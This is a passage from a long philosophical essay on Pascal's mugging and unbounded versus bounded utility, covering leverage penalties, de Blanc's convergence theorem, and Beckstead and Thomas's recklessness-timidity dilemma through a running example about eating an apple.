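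The opposing answer is that the complaint about motives is also a complaint about choices, because an agent's reasons affect what it would do if the facts were different, and a theory of choice has to cover those cases too. The shopkeeper who is honest only to protect his reputation may cheat a tourist who will never come back. Someone who avoids cigarettes only to improve their chance of infinite value should start smoking if they learn that smoking improves it. And an agent that has adopted a policy of eating when hungry should abandon it after reading the weak study in favour of fasting, provided that the expected gain from fasting is greater than the loss from changing its habits.

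This answer seems stronger to me than it may first appear, and the extended decision rule shows why.

Bostrom himself worries that a justification based on infinite prospects is "too brittle and too rationalistic" to be the real reason genocide is wrong. Suppose astronomers found mounting evidence that the universe is infinite and that our acts have little connection with any infinite payoff. Under the rule, the wrongness of genocide would then depend on a shrinking chance that the astronomers were mistaken, or on some very faint remaining connection.

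Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss a principle that removes part of this worry. Under this principle, the agent compares two outcomes by adding up the differences in value for each person, or for each region of space and time. If eating the apple makes one person better off by 1 and changes nothing else, the sum is 1, however many other people the universe contains. So the apple counts even if the agent is certain that the universe is infinite. But an act's own infinite effects could still outweigh the apple. Tarsney and Wilkinson expect any reasonable extension of this approach to treat predictable infinite effects as overwhelmingly important.

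How damaging this is depends on which cases a theory of choice has to get right. On the strictest standard Bostrom describes, one sufficiently absurd verdict in any possible case refutes a theory, and Infinite research vs. utopia probably provides one. On the most lenient, a theory only has to give sensible advice in the cases people are most likely to meet, so a theory on which the agent usually eats lunch might pass. But it may fail even this standard, because Freeman's apple is a very ordinary case, and one weak study about afternoon productivity could be enough to make the agent put the apple back.

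## Can probabilities fall fast enough to keep vast payoffs from dominating?

One weak study could outweigh the agent's hunger only because the agent found a payoff of 10^30 units about as believable as a small one. Some of Freeman's commenters thought this was the mistake, because we should believe a stranger less the more he promises. If credences fall fast enough as payoffs grow, an agent with unbounded utility can again decide whether to eat the apple by considering its ordinary effects, such as relieving hunger.

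The reader's credence that Freeman can grant at least 2^N units of utility can't rise as N rises, because anyone who can grant 2^11 units can also grant 2^10. One commenter suggested a credence of 4^-N, which falls by three-quarters each time the payoff doubles.

| Freeman can grant at least | Credence | Credence × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 4 units | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
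| 8 units | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
| 1,024 units | About one in a million | About 1/1,000 | 0.999 |
| 2^N units | 1/4^N | 1/2^N | 1 - 1/2^N |

However many rows the reader adds, the total stays below 1. Even this total is too high, because it counts a god who can grant 1,024 units again in every row above. So all these gods together are worth less than one apple. In Freeman's actual offer, the reader would also need a long run of tails to win a large prize, so the dollar would buy even less.

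The result depends on how fast the credences fall. With a credence of 2^-N, every row would add 1 and the total would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Another commenter pointed out that the credence could approach zero more slowly than this as the payoff grew, and saw no reason to suppose that it would fall this fast.

A later discussion of the same problem offers a reason why credences might have to fall fast enough. An agent's credences in rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, but they would if its credence that exactly N people exist were at least 1/N for every large N. However, this argument only limits the agent's credences in most numbers, and muggers can pick the exceptions. For example, an agent could have a credence of 1/2 in a payoff of 10, 1/4 in a payoff of 10^10, 1/8 in a payoff of 10^(10^10), and so on. These credences add up to exactly 1, and the expected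 utility is infinite.

### The price of a finite total

The commenter's rule requires zero credence in a god who can grant unlimited payoffs. Such a god can grant 2^N units for every N, so credence in him can't be higher than 4^-N for any N, and only zero is that low. The commenter accepted this. He saw why nobody should give zero credence to an ordinary claim, such as that an invisible dragon lives in a garage, but saw no reason not to give it to the claim that this god exists.

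Others asked what he would do if physicists found a well-supported theory of everything that implied a limitless god. Because he gives such a god a probability of zero, he would have to reject the theory whatever the evidence. One reply compared the god to a fair coin landing heads forever, which also has a probability of zero. Someone who sees every flip except the first ten, and sees only heads, should raise that probability from zero to 1/1,024. But this takes infinitely many observations, so it is little help to an agent with limited time to decide whether to eat lunch.

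Freeman said that in practice he highly recommended giving zero credence to his being a god, but he doubted that a standard theory of credences would allow it. Solomonoff's prior treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the agent's observations, and roughly halves the agent's initial credence for every extra bit in the program. Freeman suspected that a universe with a limitless god has a shorter program than one whose god has some particular, enormous limit, because the second program has to specify the limit. Another commenter replied that a limitless god could presumably answer questions that no computer program can, in which case no program could simulate him and Solomonoff's prior would give him zero credence. The commenter admitted that this convenient result might be a flaw in the prior.

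Zero credence in a limitless god isn't enough. Hájek and Smithson's argument, that any positive credence in a St Petersburg game gives an option infinite expected utility, also works against credences that fall with the payoff. One forum writer adapts it to a game that pays 2^(10^N) units if the first head comes on flip N. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10^-20 that skipping lunch leads to a round of this game. A first head on flip 1 then adds about 5 × 10^-18 units to the expected utility of fasting, one on flip 2 adds about 3 billion, and one on flip 3 adds about 10^280. The agent can't doubt the larger prizes more than the smaller ones, because it has already accepted that a fair coin decides between them. To avoid an infinite expected utility, it has to give zero credence to the whole game, although every prize in it is finite.

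*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, argues that, given results like those of Beckstead and Thomas, the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is this sort of extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. But it concedes that an agent whose credences fall as the payoff grows may still take some long shots, and that evidence could undo this penalty on large payoffs.

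This concession matters because recklessness concerns how an agent ranks gambles whose odds it knows. Suppose engineers have checked a machine and found that it offers a 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units to anyone who gives up an apple. An agent with unbounded utility should still give up the apple to play. Lower credences make the agent doubt that such machines exist, but they don't change what it would do if it found one.

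### Hanson's leverage penalty

The only support for the figure of 4^-N is that it makes the sum finite. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason credences might fall as payoffs grow, and Yudkowsky (2013) worked out some of its consequences in *Pascal's Muggle*.

Yudkowsky begins with the more familiar penalty for complexity. If a mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, his victim can answer that a full description of the mugger, his powers and his motives would take more than 332 bits, so the credence is below 10^-100. That answer fails if the mugger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives, because the description would have to be about a googol bits long to make the credence small enough.

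Hanson proposes penalising a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would let the agent affect, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If one person controls the fate of a googolplex others, almost everybody in that world is one of the others. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for someone's fate, and that fate to be decided up to ten times. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/X chance of holding this kind of power over X people. Multiplying that chance by X lives gives an expected value of at most 100 lives, whatever number the mugger names.

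This reasoning applies to a god who will rescue X strangers if the agent skips lunch. It applies less clearly to the god who offers the agent itself 10^30 units, because the agent doesn't belong to a crowd of powerless people in that case. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a kidnapper who threatens to make one victim immortal and keep them in discomfort for 3^^^3 years. A defender of the penalty could count moments instead of people, since hardly any moment in such a long life would be the one that decided the victim's fate. But that wouldn't help with a single moment of enormous value, which unbounded utility seems to allow.

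### The muggle under the torn sky

A penalty this severe can make an agent impossible to persuade. In Yudkowsky's story, the victim refuses to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky and people in the next street start screaming. With an initial credence of one in a googolplex, he would need about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain can take in. Whatever he saw, it would be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the vision.

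A few days later, at the physics institute where he works, a colleague shows him simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He notices that if they are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. People alive today would then have enormous leverage, so he concludes that the equations must be wrong.

The penalty causes no such trouble at the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies humanity can reach might support 10^80 centuries of life, and that about a hundred billion humans have been in a position to affect that outcome. The penalty for being one of them is about 10^-68, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The eyes send the brain roughly a megabit per second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence.

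Yudkowsky also found a partial solution for larger numbers. Suppose the victim initially assigns a probability of 1/X to the mugger's claim that he will save X lives, and the tear in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The victim's credence rises to a billion divided by X, and multiplying by X lives gives a billion lives in expectation. So he hands over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Whether he pays now depends on the strength of the evidence and no longer on how many lives the mugger claims to save. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspicious and "overly clever".

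The leverage penalty alone would not stop remote possibilities from deciding whether the agent eats lunch. Suppose a god offers the agent X apples' worth of utility for fasting, and the agent's credence that he exists is 1/X. The offer's expected value is one apple. If the agent then has a dream about the god that is ten times more likely if he exists, the expected value rises to ten apples and the agent should fast.

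A complexity penalty prevents this. If the god takes 100 bits to describe, the agent divides his credence by another 2^100, and the offer is worth about 10^-30 apples before the dream and 10^-29 after it. The offer would be worth as much as the apple only if a voice from the sky correctly predicted a hundred coin flips, which seems a reasonable amount of evidence to demand.

The sum also needs both penalties to converge. Without the complexity penalty, the agent would have a credence of 1/X in saving X people, 1/(X + 1) in saving X + 1 people, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities would add one life to the total. With both penalties, each possibility adds only its complexity factor, and Yudkowsky expects the sum to converge. He also called the proposal recent and weak, and the problem wide open.

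### Has the agent earned these credences?

Yudkowsky's mugger has another argument against the penalty. If the sky did open, he says, the victim would surely take him seriously. But a lifetime of sensory evidence can favour a hypothesis by a factor of at most about 10^(10^26). If that much evidence would be enough, the victim's credence now must be at least about 10^-(10^26), which makes an offer of 3^^^3 lives irresistible.

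Yudkowsky replies that he would change his mind if the sky opened, but won't pay until it does. He admits that this is incoherent by the usual standards but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. A mathematician might give a theorem a credence of 50%, then see a clever lemma and realise that the theorem was always a likely consequence of the axioms. Similarly, seeing evidence that should practically never occur would give Yudkowsky a reason to reconsider his original credence, while merely imagining it does not.

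This is a fair description of how sensible people think, but it weakens the case for the penalty. If seeing the sky open would convince the agent that its tiny credence had been an error, it should already give some credence to having made that error. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of error would make 3^^^3 lives decisive, unless the agent penalises that possibility as well.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that an agent shouldn't believe a god is unlikely just to keep vast payoffs from dominating its calculations. He argued that the slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs" applies even more strongly to credences, because they are supposed to describe the world. Hanson's argument about leverage partly answers this objection, since it would be a reason for doubt even if the agent had no decision to make, but the 4^-N proposal has no such defence.

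*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* nevertheless calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and looks for a solution in the agent's policy. Muggers point guns rather than bananas because people pay muggers who have guns. Likewise, someone who pays whoever names the largest number will meet many people naming large numbers. So the agent should treat 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 alike when the only support for either figure is that somebody said it. A commenter objected that this wouldn't matter to an agent without a leverage penalty, because even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest would outweigh the ordinary, finite harm of attracting liars. The policy helps Freeman's hungry person even less, since nobody would gain by tricking them out of an apple.

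### Short programs and de Blanc's theorem

A complexity penalty alone provably cannot keep vast payoffs from dominating. Suppose a genie will reward fasting with as many units of utility as the number some computer program prints. The description of this hypothesis is only slightly longer than the program. Each extra bit halves the agent's credence, but a slightly longer program can print a number so much larger that the expected utility of fasting still rises.

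The proof comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He represents the agent's acts and their results as whole numbers. The world is then a function that turns each input into an output, and the agent has seen what it does to finitely many inputs. He assumes three things:

1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen.
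2. Each of these has a positive credence. The credences themselves needn't be computable, but some program must be able to work out, from the code for any hypothesis, a positive number that the agent's credence in it doesn't fall below.
3. Utility depends on the output. Ignoring plus and minus signs, it is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Given these assumptions, the expected utility of an input the agent hasn't tried does not converge to a finite value. An agent with a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if that function is bounded.

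De Blanc's proof uses a variant of the busy beaver numbers, which grow too fast to compute. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the untried input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function always stays above B, because such a function could be used to write a program whose output exceeds the function's bound. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen but gives the untried input a result at least as good, or as bad, as the record number. By the second assumption, the credence in this hypothesis has a computable lower limit, so it can't always shrink as fast as B grows. Infinitely many of these hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, or at most -1, to the sum, so the sum can't converge.

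In this model, the agent knows exactly what a familiar input will do, so the theorem wouldn't cover eating an apple if the result were always the same. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, in a world whose response can depend on everything the agent has done before. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way that meets a similar computability condition, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If its utility is also unbounded below in this way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The problem then applies to a familiar apple as much as to a new fruit.

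De Blanc thinks the most doubtful assumption in this version is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. This is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and family rather than the friends and family themselves. Without this assumption, his proof no longer applies, but the sum might still diverge, and he thinks the argument may extend to some other utility functions.

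He also mentions an unbounded, uncomputable utility function whose expected utility is finite. Its value is the complexity of everything the agent perceives, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces those perceptions. A short program can't generate very complex perceptions, so the payoffs grow slowly enough relative to the falling credences to keep expected utility finite. However, people don't want lunch for its complexity, so this function doesn't describe their preferences.

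Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses. One of Freeman's commenters thought that known physical limits on how densely matter can process information might justify this. Someone replied that the agent would then have to be certain that the limits are real. Somebody else called the exclusion of awkward hypotheses ad hoc, and was told that a "principled hack" was needed. The precedent was set theory, where mathematicians responded to Russell's paradox with restrictions on which sets can exist, which looked artificial but worked.

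The leverage penalty might qualify as a principled hack. It avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating his second assumption, that credences have a computable lower limit. When a credence shrinks with the payoff, a program would need the size of the payoff to calculate that limit. In general, it can get this only by running the hypothesis, which may never finish. That isn't obviously a serious drawback, since nobody can fully compute Solomonoff's credences either. The theorem therefore proves that an agent with unbounded utility can't set its credences by complexity alone, but not that unbounded utility is hopeless.

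### Funnels and bullets

The forum writer who adapted Hájek and Smithson's game pictures the problem with a chart in which each star represents a possible outcome of an act. Less probable outcomes are further to the right, and better or worse outcomes are further from the horizontal axis. If payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink, the stars spread out above and below the axis toward the right, and the act has a "funnel-shaped" profile. If payoffs grow slowly enough, the stars' contributions taper off, and he calls the profile bullet-shaped.

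Eating an apple might have a funnel-shaped profile like this one:

| Possible result of eating | Credence | Utility | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant snack | Almost 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad stomach ache | 10^-3 | -100 | 0.9 |
| A god of orchards is delighted | 10^-20 | 10^25 | About 10^5 |
| A rival god is furious | 10^-30 | -10^45 | About -10^15 |
| A visitor from another dimension sees a good omen | 10^-50 | 10^80 | About 10^30 |

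The first two rows describe how a person would normally think about an apple. Each later row makes everything above it negligible, and the total changes sign as the possibilities get stranger. The numbers are invented, but the forum writer argues that the expected value of ordinary acts follows this pattern for an agent whose utility rises in direct proportion to the number of lives saved. In his example, giving $7,000 for malaria nets at first has an expected value of about one life saved. Then the donor considers that a net might save a visitor from another dimension who goes on to rescue 10^(10^(10^10)) people, or to kill them.

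A commenter doubted that the funnel was so troublesome, arguing that most bizarre possibilities are neither very good nor very bad, so the stars should cluster near the middle, and that an act with good likely effects may well have good unlikely ones too. The writer agreed that most new possibilities would hardly change the total, but replied that there would always be another that made all the earlier ones negligible by comparison. That seems right if the profile is a funnel. The commenter's better point was that nobody had listed an act's remote effects and estimated their probabilities to find out whether it is.

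### When can the agent stop searching?

Freeman objected that a person who tried to weigh every unlikely god would end up following whichever ones had come to mind in the last minute. The funnel shows when he is right. An agent that stops after the third row of the table eats the apple, one that stops after the fourth throws it away, and one that stops after the fifth eats it. Adding more rows doesn't help, because the running total never settles toward a limit.

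With credences like the first commenter's, the agent can stop considering gods early. Once it has considered those who can grant up to 2^20 units, all the more powerful gods together can add no more than 2^-20, or about a millionth of an apple. If a passer-by then tells it about a god who can grant 2^1,000 units, it can keep eating without recalculating. It doesn't need a low limit on its utility to do this, but it does need to know how much the gods it hasn't considered could add. Knowing that the sum converges, but not how fast, would be much less useful.

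The reply that the agent could estimate or prove whether eating pleases more gods, without considering them one at a time, is also right when the sum converges. We can know that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on comes to 1 without adding every fraction. When the sum diverges, though, there is no total to estimate. De Blanc's construction causes the same trouble for the difference in utility between eating and fasting. Some of his hypotheses can give a vast payoff to anyone who eats and an ordinary afternoon to anyone who fasts, and the differences then also fail to converge. So an agent that meets his conditions can't avoid Freeman's charge by estimating or proving which option has the higher expected utility.

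Even finite expected utilities don't guarantee that the agent will ever eat. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with credences much like Solomonoff's, to a wide range of utility functions. Some of these leave the agent with no best policy. In one example, the agent should act eventually, but it is always better to act one step later. Suppose an apple is worth 2 - 1/n units if the agent eats it on day n, and nothing if the agent never eats it. Every plan is worth less than 2, but whichever day the agent chooses, the next day is better. To guarantee a best policy, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that histories that match for long enough must have nearly the same value. The apple's utility function isn't continuous, because eating it on day one million is worth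 almost 2 and never eating it is worth nothing, even though the two histories match until that day.

One of Freeman's commenters had pointed out that people can choose an AI's utility function even if they can't choose their own. In the comments on the 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, someone took this further and asked why anyone would build an AI with unbounded utility if human utility is bounded. The answer was that an AI should serve a whole population, and that a large enough group may have practically unlimited aims even if each member's are modest. For example, people who want ordinary comforts may find that building a civilisation is the best way to get them. The questioner wasn't persuaded, because the utility functions of people today already include whatever they want for future generations.

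The designers of an AI would also have to choose its initial credences, and Yudkowsky offered his combined penalty partly for that purpose. But credences can be wrong about the world, and an AI built to disbelieve in vast payoffs might keep disbelieving even after the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers. An AI with a limit on its utility could accept that the mugger was telling the truth and still decide how much his offer was worth.

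## Should the agent's utility be bounded, and what would that cost?

Freeman's own remedy was to limit utility. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 10^12 apples to the agent. A god can still promise 10^30 years of bliss, or 3^^^^3 of them, but the agent values either promise at less than 10^12 apples. At a credence of 10^-20, fasting for this god has an expected utility below a hundred-millionth of an apple, so the agent eats.

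If utility has a limit, the offers of rival gods no longer have to cancel exactly. When two gods each offered 10^40 units, the agent could eat only if its credences in them matched to within 10^-40. With a limit of L, a difference of d in the probability of the best possible outcome is worth at most d × L.

| Limit, in apples | Most that a difference of 10^-9 can be worth | Most that a difference of 10^-26 can be worth |
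|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1,000 | 10^-14 |
| 10^18 | 10^9 | 10^-8 |
| 10^30 | 10^21 | 10,000 |
| None | No maximum | No maximum |

With a limit of 10^12, a difference of 10^-9 in probability can still outweigh the apple by a thousand to one. That seems reasonable, since a one-in-a-billion chance of the best possible outcome may well be worth a snack. A difference of 10^-26 gave fasting an advantage of 10^14 units when the gods offered 10^40, but with the limit it is worth almost nothing.

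A limit can be too high to help, as the third row shows, but it can also be too low. One simple way to set a limit of 10^12 is to give x apples' worth of good a utility of x/(1 + x/10^12). One apple then has a utility of almost exactly 1, and 10^12 apples' worth of good has half the maximum utility. If saving a life does as much good as a million apples, an agent that uses this formula for other people's lives reaches half its maximum utility after saving a million lives. It would consider saving all eight billion people only about 1% better than saving a hundred million.

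A utility limit of 10^18 lets the agent count the welfare of everyone alive today much more fully while still ignoring a probability difference of 10^-26. But to give nearly full weight to everybody who might ever live, the agent would need a far higher limit, and very remote possibilities could then once again decide whether it eats lunch.

A limit also gives every gamble a finite expected utility. If the agent values prizes in full up to 2^40 apples (about 10^12) and counts anything larger as 2^40, the St Petersburg game is worth 41 apples. The first forty flips add one apple each, and the later ones together add one more. The Pasadena game gets a single value too, because neither its gains nor its losses add up to infinity any more.

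### Can unbounded preferences be consistent?

Many decision theorists argue, independently of the lunch problem, that an agent's utility should be bounded because unbounded utility makes its preferences contradict principles that any rational agent should accept.

Paul Christiano gives a short argument of this kind in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). If utility has no limit, there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. Suppose the prizes are worth 3, 9, 27, ... apples. A game awards the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. After the game, the host offers the winner a coin flip that triples the prize on heads and takes it away on tails.

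| Final prize | Probability if the winner keeps the prize | Probability if the winner always flips again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 27 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 81 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Whatever prize the winner has, the extra flip is an improvement, because a half chance of 9 apples is worth more than 3 for sure, a half chance of 27 is worth more than 9 for sure, and so on. Yet always taking the extra flip is worse than always keeping the prize. As the table shows, its only effect is to replace a half chance of 3 apples with a half chance of nothing.

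The contradiction follows from the modest assumptions that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better improves the gamble, even if there are infinitely many results, and that no option can be both better and worse than another. A limit on utility avoids the contradiction because the series of prizes must end. A winner who already has more than half the maximum utility should refuse the extra flip.

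Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's axioms also imply a limit on utility. Savage's agent must rank every possible act, including St Petersburg games. His axiom P7 requires, roughly, that if one act is better than every consequence another could have, it is at least as good as the other. An agent with unbounded utility can be indifferent between two St Petersburg games and still violate P7 when one of them comes with a small extra payment.

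Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conflict from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility theory. Recklessness implies that some payoff is so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than an apple. Some second payoff is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for sure, and some third payoff is so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for sure. A single gamble can combine these chances, paying the first payoff with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on.

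This gamble is at least as good as a one-in-eight chance of the third payoff and nothing otherwise, so it is better than getting the second payoff for certain. By the same reasoning, it is better than every payoff it can give. Under what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. So this gamble would have to be better than itself.

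An agent with such preferences can predictably lose apples. Suppose it has a ticket for one of these games and can give up an apple to exchange it for a ticket to another game with the same rules but different coins. It refuses, because the tickets are equally good. But once it learns how many apples its own ticket won, it will accept the exchange whatever the number, because the unknown ticket is better than any finite prize. The agent can foresee this, but it will still lose the apple if it follows its preferences at each moment.

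MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, suggests that the agent could commit in advance to keeping the first ticket. Other agents have similar reasons to bind themselves. A stranded hitchhiker, for example, may get a lift only by sincerely promising to pay on arrival, even though walking away will then be cheaper. MichaelStJules doesn't think that needing such commitments refutes a theory of choice, but calls them messy, risky and ad hoc, and thinks a limit on utility is safer and cleaner.

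### Changing the axioms

The agent could keep unbounded utility by rejecting one of the principles that require a bound. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes new axioms that construct probability and utility by Savage's method. They allow every case that his axioms allow, and also allow unbounded utility. They treat the St Petersburg game as a "second-class citizen", like a function whose integral is infinite, and exclude wilder games from the start, such as one whose payoffs alternate between gains and losses.

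A commenter compared this to claiming to have escaped Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions, by refusing to consider the elections that cause trouble. The commenter argued that people give some credence to bizarre games and have preferences about them. The author answered that he excludes less than Savage does, and that such preferences violate Savage's axioms anyway. He was more or less willing to give the games zero credence.

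The same discussion mentions another established system, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which allows unbounded utility but gives every prospect a finite value. Unlike Savage's agent, a Jeffrey–Bolker agent doesn't have to evaluate every gamble that anyone can construct. A commenter on MichaelStJules's post objected that Savage's requirement covers physically impossible acts. MichaelStJules replied that physical impossibility usually means a very low probability, since our physics could be wrong.

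*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utility and assigns different infinite values to gambles that would ordinarily all have infinite expected utility. The agent can then prefer a gamble that is better in every case, or one that offers a higher chance of the same prize. The method requires either giving up the continuity axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities.

These proposals weaken the argument that unbounded utility must be inconsistent, but they don't prevent remote possibilities from deciding whether an agent eats lunch. An agent that follows them can still prefer a 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units to an apple. So anyone who defends a bound must also argue that this preference is wrong even if it is consistent.

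*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* restates an argument for bounded utility by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility had no limit, then for any probability of success, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble that gives the prize on success and immediate death otherwise. If no prize could justify such a gamble, utility has a limit. The paper points out that a long and happy life could still have infinite utility, provided that nothing is better. But the argument does rule out the endless series of finite payoffs that Freeman's offer depends on.

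### What the devil's offers reveal

Aumann's gamble resembles the devil's trades in the first section. Those trades started from one sure year, and each multiplied the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Suppose the dying person values happy years by the formula above, with the limit set at 10^12 times the value of one year.

| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected utility, as a share of the limit |
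|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10^12 | 0.988 | 0.4940 |
| 14 | 10^14 | 0.986 | 0.9763 |
| 15 | 10^15 | 0.985 | 0.9841 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 0.984 | 0.9840 |

This person stops after fifteen trades, with a 98.5% chance of living for another 10^15 years. That seems far more sensible than trading a sure year for almost certain death. But refusing the sixteenth trade is odd, because it would add 9 × 10^15 happy years and reduce the probability of survival by only 0.1%. With these numbers, the person would refuse even if the devil offered 10^1,000 years instead.

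Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking risky options is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a non-transitive ranking, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a theory isn't timid, then at every step it counts some trade as an improvement, provided the trade lowers the probability slightly enough and adds enough years. A long series of these trades leads from the ticket for one sure year to a ticket that almost certainly won't work. If a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

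An agent that rejects transitivity may accept every trade as an improvement and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then sell the first ticket back for a small fee and start again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept non-transitivity, though they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

The refusal at the sixteenth trade might seem less odd if people would eventually get bored with the good on offer. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that they would, and point out that the same problem arises with goods that don't become boring, such as saving people from drowning, where the hundred-millionth person saved has as much to gain as the first.

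They also describe a series in which the losses are very small. A mechanism has a 10% chance of being activated and saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 when activated, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each version saves ten times as many people as the one before if it works, and one fewer if it fails. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if it fails. A theory that is timid at this point has to deny either that every change is an improvement or that a thousand improvements make the final version better than the original.

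An agent's utility can be bounded even if value isn't. An agent could agree with endoself that twice as many happy people are twice as good, but be so averse to risk that its utility, the quantity it averages when choosing between gambles, still has a maximum. This makes the limit easier to reconcile with ethics, but the agent's choices don't change, so it still refuses the trades.

A milder aversion to risk doesn't prevent recklessness if utility is unbounded, because a large enough prize can make up for any positive weight, however small. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a cautious agent give an unlikely prize less weight than its probability. Suppose the agent squares the probability, so that a 10^-20 chance gets a weight of 10^-40. If a god offers 10^50 units for fasting, fasting is still worth 10^10 apples.

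### Close to the limit

An agent near the upper limit of its utility can make strange choices even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin flip for someone whose utility would be very close to the limit after 10^10 extra years of happy life.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second option | 10^80 years of happy life | 2 hours of misery |

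The extra years add almost nothing to this person's utility, while the second hour of misery noticeably lowers it. So the person chooses the first option, giving up a 50% chance of a vastly longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more bad hour.

If the agent cares about other people, bounding its utility can also lead it to choose what is worse for everyone it is trying to help. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that combining bounded utility with an additive view of value can favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose the agent must choose between two coin flips. In the first, Ann and Bob both get 11 good years on heads and none on tails. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets 10 good years and which gets none. The first is better for each of them, because it offers the same half chance of more good years. But it might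 produce no good years at all, while the second is sure to produce 10, so an agent whose utility is almost at its limit after 10 good years chooses the second.

An upper limit on utility isn't enough to protect the agent from threats. Yudkowsky's mugger threatened to kill 3^^^^3 people, so the agent also needs a lower limit. A lower limit may be harder to accept, because further suffering counts for less and less as utility approaches it. If the agent's utility is already near the limit when 10^10 people have suffered for a year, the agent might prefer a gamble that risks the suffering of 10^80 people to one that risks the suffering of 10^10, because the first gamble could also give one person a second enjoyable day.

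Bounded utility can even make remote possibilities more important. In an example that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering doubt, people live in a utopia, and their historians have good evidence that life was just as good in the past. But the historians can't completely rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation hid a terrible history. The people can choose either to modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, or to modestly benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true.

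Suppose there are 10 billion people, and a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible has a probability of one in a million. One policy helps all 10 billion people, but only if the theory is false. Another helps a thousand people, but only if the theory is true. If the past was good, utility is so close to its upper bound that each benefit adds only 10^-15 of what it would add after a terrible past. If we count a benefit after a terrible past as one unit, the first policy has an expected utility of about 10^-5 and the second has one of 10^-3. So the agent should choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

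A similar thing happens to the dying person who accepted fifteen of the devil's trades. If the ticket works, an apple tonight adds only about a millionth as much utility as it would if the person were about to die. The person still has a reason to eat, but more than 99.99% of the apple's expected utility comes from the 1.5% chance that the ticket won't work and this is their last meal.

### The Egyptology argument

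Beckstead and Thomas also object that timid theories let distant events affect the agent's choice. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) calls recklessness "fanaticism". He argues that rejecting it has several costs, including this one, which together make fanaticism the more plausible view.

Two of these drawbacks already appeared in the devil example, where the agent declines attractive trades and treats similar choices differently when the stakes change. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the second drawback as a dilemma, because a theory that avoids this inconsistency has to be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

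The argument about unchangeable events is named after an objection to the view that a world is as good as the average life in it. On that view, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because adding a happy life raises the average only if that life is better than the average. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson raises a parallel objection to views that reject fanaticism. Ancient Egypt had too few people for the numbers used here, so the example below uses a distant galaxy. The agent wants to maximise happy years throughout the universe and values the total by the same formula, with a limit of 10^12.

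| | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 10^15 | 0 |
| First option, here | 9 × 10^15 | 0 |
| Second option, here | 0 | 10^15 |
| Total with the first option | 10^16 | 0 |
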